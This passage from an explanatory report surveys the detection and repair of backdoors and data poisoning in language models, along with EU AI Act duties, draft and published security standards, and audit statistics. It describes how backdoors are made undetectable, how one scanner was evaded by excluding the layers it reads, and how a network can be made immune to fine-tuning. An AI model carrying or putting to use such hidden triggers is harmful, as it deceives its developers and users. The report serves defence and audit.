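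Two other projects search for a trigger's meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", which didn't set off the backdoor but would tell an auditor to look for triggers related to deployment. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find what triggered it. Their tools worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

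#### Reading the weights

A scanner may be able to find a backdoor without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The tests used two models, both small by current standards.

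The method then failed in all 16 tests against an attacker who knew how it worked. The scanner reads only part of the network, so the attacker kept that part out of the poisoned training and filled it with other values, such as random noise. The backdoor worked as well as before. This trick requires control over the training run, so someone who can only post poisoned text on the web could not use it.

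### Monitoring internal signals

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple probes could detect when backdoored models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random bad case higher than a random normal one. Some of the probes worked even though they were trained on general examples that did not include the trigger.

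Antoun and colleagues found signals inside the Gaperon models that could serve the same purpose, but they already knew the triggers and used them to choose which signals to monitor.

A probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one beforehand. Even with a high AUROC, most of its alarms may be false. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger and the probe wrongly flags one normal prompt in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for each real one. An operator could still act on the alarms with little effort, for instance by sending flagged requests to a different model.

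| Method | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small, fixed trigger and a short list of outputs | Designed for image classifiers |
| Scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues | A fixed phrase, and a model that reproduces its poisoned examples | Found 41 of 47; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Token ranking by Hughes and colleagues | A known bad behaviour, and a trigger on the list of candidates | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases; jailbreaks caused false leads |
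| Khilar's reading of the weights | An attacker who has not hidden the backdoor from this method | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors; 0 of 16 hidden ones |
| Probes | The trigger appears while someone is monitoring | AUROC above 99 per cent on test backdoors |

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better scanners can't rule out failures like Khilar's. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical scanner can find every backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes all the bank's tests, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

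Their first construction uses digital signatures. The company adds a component to the network that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if so, overrides the normal answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input. The bank could query the model for years without finding one, and even having examples of triggered applications would not help it make another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography requires the same assumption. An expert who examined the network's weights might still notice the extra component.

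The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which fills a network's first layer with random numbers and trains only the last layer. The company trains on honest data and departs from the method only by hiding a secret pattern in the "random" numbers. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A similar result for another simple kind of network assumes that a different problem is also hard to solve.

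These networks have a single hidden layer. In larger networks, developers normally train the random starting weights further, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second kind of backdoor could survive that training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a large class of deep networks. Its backdoored models are statistically so close to honest ones that even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart.

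#### Does this apply to poisoned data?

All of these proofs assume that the attacker trains the model, so none covers an attacker who controls only some of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors from data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral signatures had already exposed some. They did not prove this, and other researchers published attacks that evaded spectral signatures in the same year.

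Kaneko (2026) proves a more limited result about poisoned data in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. When an attacker plants a backdoor by pairing triggered inputs with bad answers, ordinary training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, could run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training run will fail to learn it too.

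Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. The other version combined all 16 numbers using a secret key. The models fitted most of their training examples, but on new lists neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than chance.

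So a data poisoner can't plant a signature check like the one in the bank's model this way. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may exist only after an attack has been discovered. In one test, Kaneko managed without them by using an existing search tool to propose likely triggers. This worked for triggers that combined up to about eight separate strings, but mostly failed at ten. The proof also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has specially optimised, such as the images in gradient matching, and it doesn't cover whether a defender could detect a backdoor.

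A company that trains its own model on doubtful data can reasonably hope that a better scanner will find more backdoors. If it downloads a model from a stranger, a clean scan is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the stranger may have controlled the whole training run. A client who pays for training could ask for proof that the provider ran the agreed procedure, but would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in it.

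### Repairing a poisoned model

If a developer finds or suspects a backdoor, the easiest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean examples. This worked in some tests by Souly and colleagues, where the new examples trained the model to do the opposite of what the attacker wanted. It failed on the models in *Sleeper Agents*, where, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. One explanation is that training against false triggers teaches the model to react only to the real one.

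This training works better when developers disturb the model's internal signals instead of searching for bad prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one such technique, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models researchers tested.

An attacker who supplies a finished model can also make it resistant to repair. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone with a network's weights can convert it into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under ordinary gradient training. The new network is redundant enough that a small change to any single weight has no effect, so every gradient is zero. A developer would notice that fine-tuning did nothing and could take that as a warning.

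#### Pruning

Pruning, which removes parts of a network, could work well if a backdoor occupies a few dedicated parts, like the trigger filters in *BadNets*, while general ability is spread widely. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their collection by removing half of the attention heads, half of another type of layer, or half of all weights.

Some backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads cut these backdoors' average success rate from about 21 to 10 per cent, and removing half of the other layers cut it to 7 per cent. The models lost roughly a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test, a heavy loss for a product. Removing half of all weights nearly eliminated the backdoor, but the test score fell to about 30 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

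Pruning worked less well against backdoors that made a model's answers negative. Removing half of the heads or layers lowered the backdoors' success rate from 46 to about 26 per cent, but also lowered the score on the knowledge test from 58 to about 44 per cent. With 90 per cent removed, the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet 61 to 81 per cent of their answers were negative, more than before pruning. This suggests that some backdoors are spread through the network as widely as ordinary skills, and a developer can't know which kind a model has before trying to prune it.

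*DualSentinel* (2026) lists another family of repairs, which merges the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model. This requires a clean model of the same design, which the developer may be able to use instead of repairing the suspect one.

#### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. A simple version reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the poisoned text. The developer has to know which text is poisoned. If a search finds only 200 of 250 poisoned documents, unlearning those 200 may leave the poisoned behaviour in place, because the model also learned it from the other 50. Approximate methods also don't guarantee that the resulting model matches one trained without the poison.

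The voting method makes exact unlearning much easier. A developer who finds a poisoned example can delete it and retrain only the classifier trained on it. If the data is split into 1,000 parts, this takes about a thousandth of the computation used in the original training.

#### Going back to a trusted copy

The most dependable repair is to return to a copy of the model saved before it trained on the poisoned data, remove that data and repeat the later training. Developers can do this without knowing the trigger, but they need to know which data was bad and when the model first trained on it, which is a good reason to keep provenance records.

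How much training must be repeated depends on the stage at which the poison entered. If someone corrupted a fine-tuning file, the developer can go back to the pretrained model. For LLM-jp-4, that would mean repeating only the fine-tuning and any later stages, which used far less data than pretraining. If the poison came from the web, it may be scattered throughout the pretraining data, and only the untrained network is certain to be clean.

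A developer can't safely choose a saved copy of a model just by testing it for the backdoor. In the 250-document experiment, the larger models began to write gibberish only after training on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents. A copy saved after the 80th might pass the test even though it had already partly learned the backdoor. If training continued from that copy, any poison left in the data could complete the backdoor sooner than if the copy were clean.

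#### Blocking a backdoor without removing it

A developer can also leave the backdoor in place and make it harder to use. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, it can no longer flip the answer. This works whatever the weights contain, including a backdoor that nobody could detect. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The method suits images and numerical records better than text, where changing a few words at random can change the meaning.

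### How would anyone know that a repair worked?

A developer who knows the trigger can test the model by using it in many prompts and counting the bad answers. If 300 attempts produce none, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent for prompts of that kind. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts may still succeed.

The test also has to include inputs other than the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also make backdoored models answer harmful requests, so a repair could stop the original phrase from working but leave its variants active. The developer should also repeat the test after every later stage of training, since Sanderson and colleagues found that later poisoned data can bring a backdoor back.

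When the trigger is unknown, good behaviour on ordinary prompts is little evidence that a repair worked, because the model behaved well on those prompts before the repair. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models scored up to 10 per cent higher or lower than matching clean ones on a standard test of truthfulness. An auditor could treat a smaller difference after a repair as a possible sign that it worked, but would usually have no matching clean model to compare with.

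A developer could get better evidence of whether a repair works by first planting a harmless backdoor of its own. If that backdoor still works after the repair, others probably do too. Removing it is an encouraging sign if the real backdoor is of a similar kind. In the pruning results, a developer who tested only a backdoor that suppressed refusals would have been too optimistic about those that changed a model's tone.

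## What do standards and laws require of developers?

The European Union's AI Act, which explicitly mentions data poisoning, requires companies that supply certain AI systems in the EU to provide an "appropriate" level of protection. They do not have to prove that a large model is free of poison, which no filter or scanner can do. Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 27090 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and guidance from security agencies and industry groups is only advice.

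### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. The technical protections must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and model poisoning (European Commission, *Article 15*). In the Act, "model poisoning" means attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", such as corrupting a model that a developer then downloads and fine-tunes.

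The duty falls mainly on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. For example, a company that makes recruitment software by fine-tuning a model from Hugging Face has to consider poisoning in both its own data and the downloaded model, even if it knows nothing about the data used to train that model.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the areas covered, along with safety components of products such as medical devices. The loan-approval model in Goldwasser and colleagues' example would probably be high-risk if the applicants were individuals, but the broadband company's support chatbot probably would not be.

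A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. For the most capable of them, Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity but does not mention data poisoning. The Act's most explicit wording on poisoning therefore doesn't directly cover chatbot pretraining, the stage an attacker would target by planting text on the open web. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions for both kinds of AI and notes that researchers had paid these provisions little attention.

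The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may not cover everyone who can poison data. An employee who edits a fine-tuning file is not obviously a third party, and a customer who rates a chatbot's answers is authorised to do so. But the sentence on data poisoning covers attacks on the training data and does not specify the attacker, so a provider would be unwise to leave insiders out of its assessment.

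Another paragraph of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that its biased outputs become inputs for later operations. This could apply to a fraud detector that retrains on its own past decisions, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

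### Why the duties do not apply yet

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. White & Case gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

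The amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the change. In May 2023, the European Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

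The delay matters because Article 15 does not say how much protection is appropriate, and a harmonised standard is meant to help with that. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the European Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains, and can then list it in the Official Journal. If a provider follows a listed standard, regulators presume that it has met the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". Providers may use other methods, but they must show that those methods are good enough.

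The first listed standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its listing to 14 October 2026. European Parliament Research reports that it was still the only listed standard that month, and that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers of those models can follow a code of practice, but it does not give them the legal presumption that a listed standard would.

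### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The standard intended to support Article 15's cybersecurity rules, prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN sent it out for comment in May 2026, and Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), accepted comments until 15 July. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. That would leave nearly 11 months before the first high-risk duties apply, although the Commission would need time to review the standard.

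CEN and CENELEC may publish prEN 18282 without their usual final vote. Under a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip that vote for a delayed AI standard that passes the comment stage and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, its first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

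Under the draft, a provider identifies its system's assets, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then chooses measures. The draft treats data poisoning and model poisoning separately. For each, it has sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the attack, matching the five verbs in Article 15. Other sections cover tests of resistance to poisoning, criteria for passing them, and documentation.

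The draft uses some terms differently from the ISO/IEC 27000 series. In the draft, a "measure" is any action that addresses a risk, and a "control" is a measure that limits the consequences of an attack. In the 27000 series, both would be controls. The draft also defines data poisoning to include corrupting the documents a model retrieves while answering, so a company could report a data-poisoning incident even if its model's weights were clean.

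The draft standard prEN 18282 does not cover ordinary computer security, but under a recital of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers should also take the underlying computer infrastructure into account. A provider that followed only the draft could have a good process for finding poisoned examples and still let a former employee log in and edit the dataset.

The draft states that providers cannot eliminate all AI-specific risks, and that the techniques for reducing them are more mature for some kinds of system than for others. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another one and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility seems sensible, because requiring a certified defence would make large language models almost impossible to supply. But it also gives providers a lot of discretion, and regulators may find it hard to reject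 a well-written justification for a weak measure.

A fixed pass mark, such as requiring a filter to catch 90 per cent of a set of known poisoned documents, would be easier to enforce. But developers might then tune their filters to that set, and attackers could study it. Koh and colleagues' attacks on outlier filters suggest that such a filter could fail badly against poison designed to pass it.

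### ISO/IEC 27090

The international standard on AI security, ISO/IEC 27090, came out on 14 October 2026. According to the Serbian standards body's record, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), the standard is for organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI systems. It covers threats and ways to reduce them. It contains advice rather than requirements, so an organisation cannot breach it as it could a law.

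Clause 5 covers how to apply information security to AI. Clause 6 describes types of compromise, including data and model poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultant's summary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on what each one is, what it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it.

Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with one another. These interactions can matter a lot in data poisoning, because a developer who assessed each measure separately could miss a weakness like the one in the broadband company's customer ratings.

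Annex A maps attacks to the stages of an AI system's life cycle and to the assets involved, much as Kawamoto and colleagues did in their survey. A developer can also start with an asset, such as a labelling process, and look up the attacks that could affect it. Of the other two annexes, one covers AI versions of conventional attacks and the other covers federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

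ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Its earlier post on the final draft, *AI security standard 27090*, calls these risks "underrepresented". A change in the standard's title may reflect a change of focus. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) gives the project's title at the time as referring to "threats and failures", whereas the published title refers to "threats and compromises". This does not prove that the committee removed material on accidents, but "failures" would have covered them more naturally.

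For data poisoning, ISO/IEC 27090's lack of attention to insiders is the more serious problem, because insiders have direct access to the training files. ISO/IEC 27002 already covers access rights and staff screening, and established security practices remain essential according to ISO/IEC 27090's official abstract. Developers who use both standards can cover most of the gap, but those who treat ISO/IEC 27090 as a complete checklist might not.

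### Other standards and guidance

NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, defines attacks and discusses the known defences and their limits. It is mainly meant to give developers, researchers and standards writers a shared vocabulary, so it is more useful for deciding which attacks to worry about than for checking whether a company has done enough.

In May 2025, US agencies including CISA, the NSA and the FBI published more practical guidance with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations building or using AI systems choose reliable sources, record provenance, check hashes, sign changes to data and restrict access. It also discusses the expired-domain and Wikipedia-snapshot attacks, so these research findings reached official advice within about two years.

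ETSI, another European standards body, covers AI systems from design to retirement in its standard EN 304 223. The standard divides responsibilities between developers, operators and the people who look after data. ETSI asks developers who use public training data to document where it came from and how they obtained it, because they may discover poisoning only after training. Following the standard does not give providers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

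OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) makes ten recommendations for people who build applications on language models. They include vetting data suppliers, tracking changes to datasets, filtering out anomalies and monitoring training. Another suggestion is to keep information from users in a separate database, where the owner can easily delete a bad entry.

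Two of OWASP's ten recommendations are less convincing. OWASP recommends retrieval-augmented generation to reduce false answers, but this leaves any poison in the model's weights and gives attackers a document collection to corrupt. It also lists federated learning as a way to test a model's robustness, but federated learning is a training method, and every participant is another possible source of poison.

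MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue that organises attacks by the attacker's goals and methods, and links the methods to possible mitigations. Security teams can use it to plan tests or describe incidents consistently, but it imposes no duties. An entry also doesn't confirm that training data changed a model. The catalogue lists the attack on Microsoft's Tay, where this is doubtful.

### Recommended controls and the evidence for them

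Some of these recommendations have experimental support, while others are general good practice.

| Stage | Recommended control | Where it appears | Evidence against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting web pages | Record where each page came from | ETSI, OWASP, joint agency guidance | Does not block poison, but helps developers find and remove it later |
| Downloading files from a list of links | Compare each file with its original hash | Joint agency guidance | Stops the expired-domain attack, but can discard many harmless files |
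| Buying data or labels | Vet the supplier | OWASP | Little direct evidence; an approved annotator can still cheat |
| Filtering | Remove unusual examples | OWASP | Ranges from very effective to almost useless, depending on the attack |
| Storing data | Limit access and track changes | OWASP, joint agency guidance | Blocks or reveals later tampering, but not poison already in the data |
| Training | Monitor the loss | OWASP | Unlikely to reveal a small backdoor |
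| Testing | Test resistance to attacks | OWASP, prEN 18282 | Can find known behaviours, but may miss an unknown trigger |
| Using the model | Flag unusual outputs | OWASP | Can catch a backdoor only when the trigger appears |

Hash checks have the clearest support, because they stop one specific attack completely. Access limits need less experimental evidence, since someone who can't write to a file can't poison it directly. But the effect of these limits depends on how well a company enforces them, and no laboratory test of poisoning measures that.

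Monitoring the loss sounds more useful than it probably is. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens were poisoned. Even if the loss on every poisoned token had been 10 units higher than normal, the average over the whole run would have risen by only

> 10 × 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000016

Ordinary variation between batches would hide a change that small. Monitoring might still reveal a large amount of poison or a corrupted file.

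OWASP's ten recommendations leave out some defences with better evidence. OWASP does not suggest limiting how much data comes from any one source, although Draganov and colleagues' attack worked only when a large share of the fine-tuning set was poisoned. It also omits certified defences, which would be practical for a small classifier such as a spam filter.

### What can an auditor check?

An auditor can easily check that documents exist. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the Act's requirements into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has recorded the system's error rates and completed reports of robustness tests. A missing report is a useful warning, but a complete set shows only that somebody ran the tests. An expert still has to judge whether those tests could have found poisoning.

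Checking the data itself is much harder. Bezombes and colleagues warned in 2023 that checking large datasets by hand can become impossible, and that existing standards did not seem to cover the traceability of data. The arithmetic supports their first point. If a dataset of N documents contains k poisoned ones, a random sample of n documents will include at least one of them with probability

> 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

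Suppose someone has planted 250 poisoned documents in a collection the size of FineWeb, which has 24.5 billion. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents has about one chance in 10,000 of seeing any of the poisoned ones. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would need to read about 294 million. At two minutes each, that would take one person more than 5,000 years, and the auditor would still have to recognise the poison.

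Random samples are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If an auditor picks 300 documents at random and all of them have a source and a collection date, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all the documents lack this information. Software can compare every stored file with its recorded hash. An auditor can also look up who has permission to edit the data, and ask the developer to trace one document from the finished dataset back to the original download. None of these checks shows that a web page was free of poisoned content when the crawler copied it.

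The auditor could also test the filters by planting 1,000 harmless examples of poison in a copy of the pipeline. If the filters stop them all, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they let through less than about 0.3 per cent of that kind of poison. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, an attacker would still get 250 documents through by planting about 83,000. The test also provides little evidence about other kinds of poison, so the auditor would need to choose the examples independently and change them for each audit.

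An audit of the recruitment company would face another obstacle, because the company started with a model that someone else trained. If that model were Olmo 3, the auditor could inspect the published training data. If the supplier kept the data secret, the company may be able to show only the supplier's assurances and the tests it ran itself on the finished model. A contract could require the supplier to keep provenance records and let an independent auditor see them, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get those terms.
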